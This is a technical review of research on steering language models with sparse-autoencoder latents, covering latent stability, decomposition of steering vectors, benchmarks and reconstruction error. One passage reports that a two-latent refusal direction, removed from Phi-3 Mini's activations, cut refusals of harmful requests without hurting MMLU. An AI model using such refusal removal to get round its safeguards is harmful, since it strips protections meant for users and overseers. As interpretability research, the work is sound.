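| TopK | 32 | 14% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 11% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 12% | 62% | 3% |

The ReLU SAE had the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction. Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents reduced reconstruction error but made the latents less stable. JumpReLU did well on both measures. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents at first, but in the main TopK SAEs it levelled off at about 8%.

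*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should prioritise consistency between seeds, and its results are more optimistic. With suitable design and training, TopK SAEs reached a consistency score of about 0.80. This score averages the similarity of matched latents, so it can't be compared directly with the share of latents that match.

The unstable latents may matter less for steering, since many respond to fragments of words. Switching them off also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

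The unstable latents in different SAEs covered much the same region of activation space but divided it up differently, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 features, 20 of them confined to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every SAE, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many pairs of directions can describe the same plane, so SAEs with different seeds can learn different pairs. A behaviour in such a region might have no latent of its own in a particular SAE, even though a combination of that SAE's latents could point towards it.

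### When can an SAE recover the true features?

Even with enough latents, an SAE can misjudge features that are present together. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out when this happens, and Cui and colleagues presented the theory at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They assume that an activation is a weighted sum of true features:

$$x = Ws$$

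Here each column of $W$ is a feature's direction, and $s$ lists the features' strengths, none of which is negative. The theory covers an SAE with no offsets or sparsity penalty and at least as many latents as there are true features. It also assumes that features that interfere with one another form regular patterns, such as pairs pointing in opposite directions. One of the best possible SAEs then has exactly the right decoder directions, and its latent values are

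$$z = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W s)$$

These latent values can still be badly wrong. In an example from the paper, three features share two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposing features mostly cancel, and the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$. The SAE's latent values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest feature looks strongest and the third looks absent.

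If only the second feature is present, its latent has the correct value of 1.0. The theory guarantees full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, when two features are almost never present at once.

In this theory, adding one of the decoder directions would still steer correctly. Choosing the direction is difficult, because a researcher who looks for latents that are active during a behaviour could overlook one whose feature is partly cancelled by another. Clamping would also start from the wrong value. In real SAEs, limited width and the pressure for sparsity can also make the directions themselves inaccurate.

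Cui and colleagues propose a training loss that gives less weight to errors in dimensions where many features interfere. This made the latents more interpretable in their experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder will recover the features when they are less sparse.

### Decomposing a steering vector that works

Another way to find the right combination is to start with a steering vector that already produces the behaviour. *Contrastive activation addition* builds one from $N$ pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt ends with an answer that shows the behaviour and the other with an answer that doesn't. The vector is the average difference between their activations:

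$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{+} - x_i^{-}\right)$$

Passing $v$ through an SAE to see which latents it contains gives misleading results, even though $v$ has the same dimensions as an activation. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, which they built from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

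Four of the SAE's five most active latents for this vector were also among its five most active for a vector of zeros, with nearly the same values.

| Latent | Value for the corrigibility vector | Value for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

These values come mostly from the encoder's offsets. Ordinary activations at this layer have a large negative component along latent 4888, whatever the text. The SAE has learned an offset of about +86 for this latent, which brings its usual score close to zero. A steering vector made by subtracting one activation from another loses this shared component, but the encoder still adds the offset. The vector is therefore outside the range of inputs the SAE was designed for.

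The steering vector is also much shorter than an ordinary activation, but scaling it up doesn't solve the problem because that can't restore a component the subtraction removed.

The second problem is that steering vectors need negative coefficients, which an SAE can't give. Of the latents active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts that did not show corrigibility. The vector should reduce those latents, but a ReLU sets their negative coefficients to zero, so they seem irrelevant.

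For a small example, take two decoder directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, of length 1 and at right angles. The SAE has no offsets, and its encoder uses the same directions. A steering vector $v = d_1 - d_2$ then gives

$$z = \text{ReLU}(v \cdot d_1,\; v \cdot d_2) = \text{ReLU}(1, -1) = (1, 0)$$

The reconstruction is just $d_1$. Its cosine similarity with the original vector is

$$\frac{(d_1 - d_2) \cdot d_1}{\|d_1 - d_2\|\,\|d_1\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

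If $d_1$ represented admitting mistakes and $d_2$ resisting correction, steering with the original vector would encourage the first and discourage the second, while steering with the reconstruction would encourage the first without discouraging the second.

Because an SAE cannot assign negative coefficients, it can also activate an unrelated latent. Mayne and colleagues found that latent 14004 was much more active on the prompts without corrigibility, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of latent 14004. The steering vector therefore pointed partly towards latent 3517, and the SAE activated it.

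Adding such a latent to the small example raises the cosine similarity of the reconstruction from 0.71 to about 0.91 if the new direction is perpendicular to $d_1$, but it also makes the reconstruction's labels more misleading.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations in each pair separately and then subtracting their latent values. Suppose the activations are $d_0 + d_1$ and $d_0 + d_2$, where $d_0$ is a component they share. Their latent values are $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, and the difference is $(0, 1, -1)$, which corresponds to $d_1 - d_2$. The autoencoder encodes only ordinary activations, and the difference can have negative coefficients. However, it can also contain reconstruction errors from both activations.

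### Finding the coefficients another way

Gradient pursuit, the slower search procedure introduced earlier, avoids the encoder and its offsets. It looks for a few decoder directions whose weighted sum is close to the steering vector. One set of experiments applied it to a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini. The researchers obtained this direction by comparing the model's weights with those of a version edited to stop refusing requests.

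Two latents were enough to approximate the refusal direction. Both seemed related to refusal, and one appeared to respond mostly to apologies. Removing the approximate direction from the model's activations reduced refusals of harmful requests more than removing the original direction did, and it did not lower MMLU scores.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting their average latent values. This method led to the same two latents. The agreement is encouraging, but the test used only 100 samples and one model to judge safety. The results also got worse with more or fewer latents.

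The same approach worked less well for sycophancy. The researchers built a vector from multiple-choice answers and asked Phi-3 Mini whether it agreed that everyone should eat candy for every meal. The model agreed and gave a partly incoherent defence when steered with the original vector, but with a three-latent approximation it said it agreed and then explained why the idea was bad. The latents seemed to respond to incorrect answers, repeated phrases and the multiple-choice format, so the approximation may have captured the form of the examples better than the sycophancy. The researchers found no small combination of latents that reproduced sycophancy steering in Gemma or Gemma 2.

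Avoiding the encoder does not by itself solve the problem of negative coefficients. If the search allows only positive ones, it also returns $d_1$ for the vector $d_1 - d_2$. Morise avoids this restriction by choosing a small set $S$ of latents and solving for their coefficients directly:

$$z_S = -Q_{SS}^{-1}\, t_S$$

Here $t_S$ describes how a small push along each direction would change the distance from the target behaviour, and $Q_{SS}$ describes how larger pushes interact. The formula allows negative coefficients. It also accounts for overlapping directions, so two similar latents don't both receive full strength.

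Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, train a new, small SAE on differences between activations. They match each activation from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples and subtract the second from the first. Because the SAE is trained on these differences, steering vectors are no longer unusual inputs. Its coefficients still can't be negative, but a difference such as $d_1 - d_2$ can become a single direction in the new dictionary.

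One steering vector came from the difference between unsafe and safe replies. The new SAE isolated directions in that vector related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. However, this approach requires examples of the behaviour and a new SAE for each contrast, which a general dictionary was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Combining neighbouring latents

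Many methods build steering vectors from the latents whose activations differ most between positive and negative examples. They score every latent, keep the $k$ with the highest scores and sum their decoder directions, weighting each by how active its latent usually is. Feature splitting can undermine this procedure by dividing a concept among several latents, some of which may score too low to be chosen even though they would help.

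Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. Increasing $k$ from 100 to 1,500 did not steadily improve steering. When they kept the 50 highest-scoring latents and drew another 50 at random from those ranked between 50th and 150th, some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100.

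NIFS first makes a pool of more than $k$ high-scoring latents. It takes the highest-scoring latent as a *core* latent and adds its neighbours, the latents in the pool whose directions are most similar to it. It then repeats this with the next-highest latent until it has $k$ latents in total. To set a neighbour's coefficient in the steering vector, NIFS multiplies the neighbour's usual activation by its cosine similarity to the closest core latent. For example, a neighbour with a usual activation of 4 and a similarity of 0.5 gets a coefficient of 2.

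Liu and colleagues added NIFS to four existing scoring rules. The table shows how often steering made the models' output less toxic. Without steering, the success rate was about 63% for both models.

| What the scoring rule compares | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with NIFS | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B with NIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 80.8% | 85.3% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| How often a latent is active | 73.1% | 74.6% | 72.9% | 73.3% |
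| Both of these | 72.3% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Statistical link with the behaviour | 76.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% | 75.5% |

Further tests covered steering the sentiment of the models' text and resolving conflicts between a prompt and what a model had learned in training. NIFS raised the average success rate in all 24 comparisons, with little change in fluency, but only five of the gains were larger than 2 percentage points. Most of the gains recurred on Gemma 3 12B.

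Replacing the neighbours with random latents from the same pool gave worse results, so the similarity of their directions seems to matter. It is less clear whether the neighbours are pieces of the same concept. A core latent for strong frustration or anger had a plausible neighbour for profanity, with a cosine similarity of 0.20, but a core latent for differing perspectives in relationships had a neighbour for programming errors, with a higher similarity of 0.44. NIFS depends on the original scores to find useful core latents, so it can gather parts of a divided concept but can't supply a concept that the dictionary lacks.

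## Do autoencoders that reconstruct better also steer better?

There is no good evidence that SAEs with better reconstruction steer better. In the largest comparison so far, SAEs with lower reconstruction error steered slightly worse on average, although differences in L0 could explain this. The researchers steered by adding a decoder direction to the original activation, so reconstruction error could not directly harm the output. Better reconstruction could help only if it came with better directions, and SAE training does not optimize directions for steering.

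### Ninety SAEs on three models

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model they trained five designs at six L0 levels, from about 50 to about 820. Every SAE had 16,384 latents. The designs were ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Gated. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others. The Gated SAE calculates separately whether a latent is on and how strong it is.

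The paper mainly tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents steer better. It scored interpretability with SAEBench's automated test, in which a language model uses its description of a latent to predict which of 14 short extracts activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. Ten of the 14 extracts were random, so for a rarely active latent, always predicting that no extract activates it would score about 71%.

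Wang and colleagues scored steering by following the AxBench benchmark. They took 100 latents from each SAE and added each one's direction to the residual stream while the model answered ten instructions. They tried six strengths, chose the best on five of the instructions and tested it on the other five. A language model graded the replies on the same three criteria as in the Eiffel Tower experiment. The average overall score was only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, depending on the model being steered.

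They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's $\tau$. Leaving aside a correction for ties, this is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across 90 SAEs, the correlation between interpretability and steering (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. In about 65% of the 4,005 possible pairs, the more interpretable SAE also steered better, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, where $\tau$ was 0.54. At an L0 of 160 or more, it was indistinguishable from zero.

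### What happened after selecting latents by their effect

Many latents have little effect on a model's output, and these could have hidden a stronger relationship. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for latents that strongly change the model's next-token prediction. They gave the model the words "From my experience," amplified one latent tenfold and calculated

$$\Delta C = \ln \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}}$$

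where $p$ is the probability of whichever token is most likely. If that probability falls from 40% to 10%, $\Delta C$ is about 1.39. If it rises from 40% to 80%, $\Delta C$ is about −0.69. They kept the latents with the most extreme values, trying several cut-offs in both directions.

This selection more than doubled the average steering score on all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. It also almost eliminated the correlation with interpretability ($\tau$ fell to 0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero).

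Some of the fall would be expected from the method alone. Each SAE's new score was the best result from several subsets of latents, some with only a handful. Such scores are probably noisier than an average over 100 latents, and noise weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship stays the same.

When Wang and colleagues kept only the most interpretable 10% of latents, the steering score fell by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and 19% on Gemma 2 9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen 2.5 3B. Choosing latents for their clear labels is therefore not a dependable way to find ones that steer.

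Their individual examples are less convincing. One latent in Gemma 2 2B, which responded to the symbol pi in mathematical expressions, had a perfect interpretability score but a steering score of zero. Another scored 0.57 for interpretability and 1.32 for steering, but its label was "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". Almost any sentence fits that description, so a steered reply could earn a high grade for the concept even if the latent had little effect.

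### Why did better reconstruction go with worse steering?

Wang and colleagues also compared both scores with two measures of reconstruction, for which higher values are better.

| Reconstruction measure | Correlation with interpretability | Correlation with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | −0.43 | −0.24 |
| Variance explained | −0.41 | −0.20 |

All four correlations are clearly below zero. In a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher loss recovered steered better only about 38% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between interpretability and steering to the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity but not control over the model's output.

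Differences in L0 could explain the negative correlations more simply. The 90 SAEs differ in L0 by a factor of about 16, and raising L0 almost always improves reconstruction. In these SAEs, raising L0 also tended to make latents less interpretable. If it also made them worse for steering, reconstruction and steering would be negatively correlated even if better reconstruction did no harm itself. A fair test would compare reconstruction with steering among SAEs with the same L0 on the same model, but Wang and colleagues report only the pooled figures.

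Comparisons between SAE designs also provide little evidence that better reconstruction improves steering. On Gemma 2 2B, ReLU and TopK SAEs both averaged a steering score of 0.142 before selection, although ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered in SAEBench. After selection, BatchTopK did best on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B, but ReLU did best on Gemma 2 9B.

The results show that picking the SAE with the lowest error from a mixed collection is a poor way to choose one for steering. They do not show how steering would change if a better design lowered the error at a fixed L0. Every SAE had the same width, so the results also do not show the effect of a wider dictionary.

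### When a low L0 rewards the wrong directions

Comparing SAEs at the same L0 does not solve the problem if that L0 is too low. If an SAE can activate fewer latents on a token than there are features, it can lower its error by mixing features that often occur together. This resembles hedging, but it happens because too few latents can be active on each token, not because the dictionary has too few.

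Suppose a model has one feature for refusing and one for apologising. Their directions are at right angles, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. Only refusing is present on 4% of tokens, only apologising on another 4%, and both on 2%. A TopK SAE has one latent for each feature, uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder, and may activate only one latent per token. If the latents' directions match the features, the SAE reconstructs tokens with one feature perfectly but misses one of the two features on tokens with both, so its average squared error over all tokens is 0.02.

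The SAE can do better by changing the refusal latent's direction to

$$d_{\text{refuse}} \propto f_{\text{refuse}} + 0.41\, f_{\text{apologise}}$$

Tokens with only the refusal feature now have a squared error of about 0.15, but the error on tokens with both features falls from 1 to about 0.29, which brings the average down to 0.012. This SAE has 41% less error than one with the correct directions, and anyone comparing the two by FVU at the same L0 would choose it. But steering towards refusal with its latent would also make the model apologise.

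If the SAE could activate two latents per token, the correct directions would reconstruct every token exactly. The mixed pair could not exactly reconstruct tokens that contain only refusing, because that would require a negative amount of apologising. Mixing these features therefore no longer improves reconstruction once L0 is high enough.

In a real model, nobody knows how many features are present on a typical token, so it is hard to tell whether an L0 of 50 is too low. Mixing caused by a low L0 also can't explain the negative correlations in the 90 SAEs, because better reconstruction there came largely from a higher L0, which should reduce mixing. Training favours mixed directions when too few latents are active, but when several hundred are active, it puts only weak pressure on them to be separate and meaningful.

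### Do the effects of latents add up?

Steering often combines several latents, and users would like to predict the joint effect from the individual ones. The decoder adds the latents' directions, but later layers are nonlinear, so one latent can strengthen or cancel the effect of another.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the combined effects of latents depart from the sum of their individual effects. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed the contributions of a random subset, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error. They then recorded a numerical measure of the model's behaviour, such as its preference for the correct form of a verb over the wrong one. After doing this for 256 subsets, they fitted a formula that gives each latent a fixed effect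 and tested it on another 128 subsets.

Their measure is the *SAE Additivity Residual* (SAR), the share of the variation in behaviour that the best such formula fails to explain:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(g(S) - \bar{g})^2\big]}, \qquad a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of latents left in place, $g(S)$ is the resulting behaviour and $\bar{g}$ is its average. Each $\theta_i$ is the fixed effect of one latent. The measure has the same form as FVU but applies to the model's behaviour instead of its activations.

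For example, suppose a behaviour scores 0 with neither of two latents, 1 with either alone and 4 with both. The best additive formula predicts −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5, so it is wrong by 0.5 each time. The average squared mistake is 0.25 and the variance of the behaviour is 2.25, which gives a SAR of about 11%.

Real values were often lower. Across six behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the median SAR at the main layers ranged from about 1.5% to 8%. In all 18 comparisons, the latents' own directions gave lower values than random rotations of those directions. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the value was 2.2% with the latents' directions and 12% with the rotated ones. This is evidence in favour of SAEs, because it suggests that they divide an activation into parts whose effects are easier to combine than those of arbitrary directions.

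The effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues steered by adding directions. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The sum of the individual effects left 64% of the variation in overall accuracy unexplained. Including an extra effect for each pair of directions reduced this to 39%, though it made predictions worse in five of the 14 subject areas, including law.

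### Six SAEs at one site

Ma and colleagues also tested whether SAEs with lower reconstruction error have more predictable joint effects. They compared six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma 3 1B on three tasks: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and completing a sentence with the correct person's name.

Two kinds of mistake by the additive formula were measured for each prompt and SAE. The *sign error* is how often the formula wrongly predicts whether removing certain latents will raise or lower the behaviour. The *selection regret* is how much worse the formula's top-rated subset is than the best one available. The table gives the rank correlation of each mistake with the FVU and SAR for the same prompt, using 1,800 measurements per task.

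| Task | FVU and sign error | SAR and sign error | FVU and selection regret | SAR and selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.080 | 0.269 | 0.011 | 0.220 |
| Verb agreement | −0.114 | 0.430 | 0.005 | 0.235 |
| Correct person's name | −0.013 | 0.396 | 0.028 | 0.199 |

Reconstruction error (FVU) had almost no relationship with either mistake. Where there was a slight relationship, higher FVU went with fewer sign errors. Higher SAR went with more mistakes on every task.

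The positive correlations for SAR are unsurprising, because SAR and the two mistakes all measure how badly the same additive formula fails. The near-zero correlations for FVU suggest that a user can't tell from how well an SAE reconstructs a prompt whether the effects of its latents will add up on that prompt. But the experiment kept the reconstruction error in the activation throughout, so it excluded the most direct way that error could affect behaviour.

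Six SAEs are also too few to support a general claim. The 1,800 measurements mix differences between prompts with differences between SAEs, and a comparison of the SAEs themselves has only six data points. With six points, a rank correlation would need to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate relationship between an SAE's overall FVU and the predictability of its latents could easily go undetected. The comparison also covers only one layer of a small model, and it involved removing active latents, not steering with them.

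### Predicting the strength a latent needs

If reconstruction error predicts steering poorly, some other property of an SAE might predict it better. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), Khan, Channawar and colleagues tried to use only the arrangement of the decoder directions to predict how strongly a latent must be pushed.

They selected latents linked to refusal and added each one's direction at strengths from 0.25 to 20. They defined the strength a latent needs, $\alpha^*$, as the smallest tested strength that raised the model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Their main predictor was *neighbour density*, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and the 50 most similar directions in the dictionary.

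Directions overlap, so steering along one should also push the model along its neighbours. If the neighbours also encourage refusal, the latent should need less strength. The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and $\alpha^*$ among the latents that reached the threshold. A negative value means that latents with closer neighbours tended to need less strength.

| Model | Layer | Width | Correlation | Latents |
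|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 16k | −0.29 | 88 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 65k | −0.44 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 16k | −0.51 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | 16k | −0.13 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 16k | −0.55 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 16k | −0.33 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 131k | −0.19 | 300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 131k | −0.22 | 300 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18 | 33k | about 0 | 98 |

The prediction worked best at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At that layer, the neighbours of easily steered latents were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer latents, which fits the proposed mechanism.

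At layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero. Khan and colleagues attribute this to steering that was too strong for that layer and made the output incoherent. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, 46 of 100 latents never reached the threshold. In Qwen3 8B, neighbour density did not predict the order of the latents that responded, and the latents that never responded tended to have closer neighbours, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

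Even where the ranking worked, it did not give a usable steering strength. A regression using neighbour density and two other measurements explained less than 7% of the variance in $\log \alpha^*$ on held-out latents. The coarse set of strengths may partly explain this, since most latents in Gemma 2 2B needed a strength of exactly 2, 3 or 5. The experiments also covered only refusal, and the keyword test used to identify refusals missed about 42% of them.

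Two of the conditions come close to a direct test of whether better reconstruction helps steering. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, Khan and colleagues used dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. A wider dictionary normally has lower reconstruction error, but its directions are also more crowded, and here average neighbour density rose from 0.19 to 0.32. The wider dictionary did not make refusal easier to steer. The average strength needed was 3.39 with both dictionaries, and about the same number of latents failed to reach the threshold (12 and 11 out of 100).

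A crowded neighbourhood could also be a disadvantage. If a latent is easy to steer because its neighbours move with it, steering it may cause more side effects, which Khan and colleagues did not measure.

### One direction, four behaviours

All these methods assume that a direction has a fairly stable meaning, so that adding more of it produces more of the same behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed steering vectors for which this is false. Adding one vector at four different strengths steered a language model towards four different tasks, with only one task at each strength. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards one task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

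Hewitt found these vectors by using gradient descent to search for ones that behave this way. Hewitt sees no reason to regard SAE directions as more natural than these vectors, though one could object that SAE directions would behave more regularly because they come from patterns in real activations. Hewitt invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples.

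The experiments prove that such directions exist, but not that they are common among SAE latents. The low SAR values suggest that the effects of latents already active in a prompt are often close to additive. Smaller changes had more regular effects, with SAR falling in eight of nine cases when Ma and colleagues removed only half of each latent's contribution. Steering usually makes larger changes than this and often adds a latent that the prompt did not activate, so there is less reason to expect its effects to be regular.

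Some evidence also suggests that effective steering vectors and SAE latents are often different directions. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested steering vectors for 950 concepts in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When an SAE decomposed these vectors, the latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The decomposition itself could explain some of these failures, since Mayne and colleagues showed that an SAE can give a misleading decomposition of a steering vector.

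Hewitt's result would still matter if an SAE had an FVU of zero. Such an SAE would describe every activation exactly as a sum of its decoder directions, but the later layers that turn the activation into behaviour are nonlinear. Suppose two neurons in a later layer respond to the steering strength $\alpha$ and together contribute

$$\text{ReLU}(\alpha - 2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(\alpha - 4)$$

to some behaviour. The contribution is 0 at a strength of 2, rises to 2 at a strength of 4, and is back to 0 at a strength of 6. Another pair of neurons with higher thresholds could produce a different behaviour at a strength of 8. The SAE would correctly report more and more of the same latent throughout.

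Perfect reconstruction would also cover only the activations that the model produces on ordinary text. Steering can create activations that never occur there, and the SAE's accuracy on ordinary text does not determine how the model will respond to them. A user would still have to test each latent at its planned strength, and test combinations separately.

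## How does steering with latents compare with other methods?

Prompting beats steering with SAE latents in most direct comparisons, and training a small adapter usually does too. Reconstruction error doesn't explain either gap, because these comparisons steer the original activation or add the error back. Much of the early gap seems to have come from poor labels and choices of latent, and researchers have since closed part of it without training better SAEs.

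### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve ways of getting a chat model to include a given concept in its replies. It steered the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. The SAE method added that latent's decoder direction to the activation. Most of the other methods learned each concept from up to 144 examples, half of which expressed it.

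For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, using five instructions to choose the best one and another five to test it. As in the Eiffel Tower experiment, a language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same grading in 2026 and give examples of both. They steered Gemma 2 9B with a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against drinking too much, which earned 1.5. When they steered it with a latent for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it gave a guide to Beijing. That reply got full marks for the concept but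 zero for following the instruction, so its overall score was zero.

The table gives some of the original results from January 2025, averaged over the four layers. In the last column, a tie counts as half a win.

| Method | What it adds or changes | Average score | Wins against the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction written by a language model | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | A trained edit to the activations | 0.741 | 89.0% |
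| LoRA | A small trained correction to the weights | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained both to detect the concept and to produce it | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Mean difference | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | The decoder direction of the latent with that label | 0.165 | – |
| SAE with examples | The decoder direction of the latent that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 48.8% |
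| Linear probe | The direction that best separates the two sets of examples | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The harmonic mean keeps these averages low. For example, a method would average about 0.165 if one reply in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero. The mean-difference vector averaged clearly higher than the SAE but beat it on only 59% of concepts.

Linear probes have no reconstruction error and were trained on labelled examples, yet they steered worse than the SAE. ReFT-r1, which also adds a single direction at the same layer, scored more than three times as high as the SAE. So for most of these concepts, some other direction steered better than that of the SAE latent with the matching label.

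Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the result is partly due to Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the trained methods still learn the concept it names, while the SAE has to steer with a latent for something else. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B were also trained on the base model's activations, not those of the chat version being steered.

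The benchmark would also not detect a loss of knowledge or mathematical ability like the one O'Brien and colleagues found after steering Phi-3 Mini towards refusal.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Wu and colleagues tried to fix the label problem by choosing, for each concept, the latent whose peak activation best separated their example texts that expressed the concept from those that didn't. This raised the average detection score from 0.70 to 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, which suggests that a latent can be very good at recognising a concept and still do little to produce it.

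Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used this difference to select latents. They give each latent an *input score*, which measures how well it tracks a pattern in the input text, and an *output score*, which measures how strongly steering with it promotes the tokens its decoder direction favours. Calculating the output score takes one forward pass and no examples of the concept.

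One of their latents was active on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". A label based on the texts that activate this latent would describe the word it responds to, but the latent mainly affected the next word. Steering with another latent, which had an output score of 0.81, produced coherent text at a suitable strength.

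Discarding latents with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective. If the same gain applied to the AxBench average, it would raise the score from 0.165 to between 0.33 and 0.50, which is above the mean-difference vector's score and a little below ReFT-r1's. Wang and colleagues, who chose latents by their effect on next-token predictions, also more than doubled their steering scores. But discarding latents doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards one of the discarded concepts.

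Latents that look alike can also have different effects. A May 2026 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes ten groups of three to five latents with similar descriptions. In each group, only one latent had a steering effect on a given prompt when the researchers multiplied its value by a negative number. In one case, the prompt was a question about the colour of a sapphire. Three latents seemed to be about blue, judging by the words they promoted, but the texts that activated one of them had no particular connection with blue.

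### Better labels for the same collection of SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They treated each latent as a detector that predicts a tag whenever it is active on more than a share $\tau$ of a post's tokens. They then scored every pairing of a latent with a tag:

$$F = \max_\tau \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + k\,\text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

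TP is the number of tagged posts that the latent picks out, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of posts it picks out that don't have the tag. The constant $k$ corrects for how common the tag is, so that scores for rare and common tags are comparable. With the chosen settings, $k$ is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, which makes a false positive count ten times as much as a false negative.

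They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with very low output scores and kept the 50 best pairings. Then they steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents at layers 17 and 32. On several forums, the average score about matched AxBench's LoRA score. Prompting still did better overall, mainly on fluency and following the instruction, but SAE steering had mostly closed the gap on the grade for expressing the concept.

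The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, the collection Wu and colleagues had used. Those in the main experiment had an L0 of only 10 or 11, lower than in AxBench, so they probably had more reconstruction error. Steering changed little when Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the test with a higher L0. Scores therefore rose a great deal without better reconstruction, which is the clearest evidence that reconstruction was not what held SAEs back in AxBench.

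Better selection accounts for part of the rise. Latents chosen by the new procedure steered better than random ones even when the judge graded both against their old Neuronpedia labels. Steering strength is a less likely cause. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench applied one strength to every latent, but in the AxBench paper Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept.

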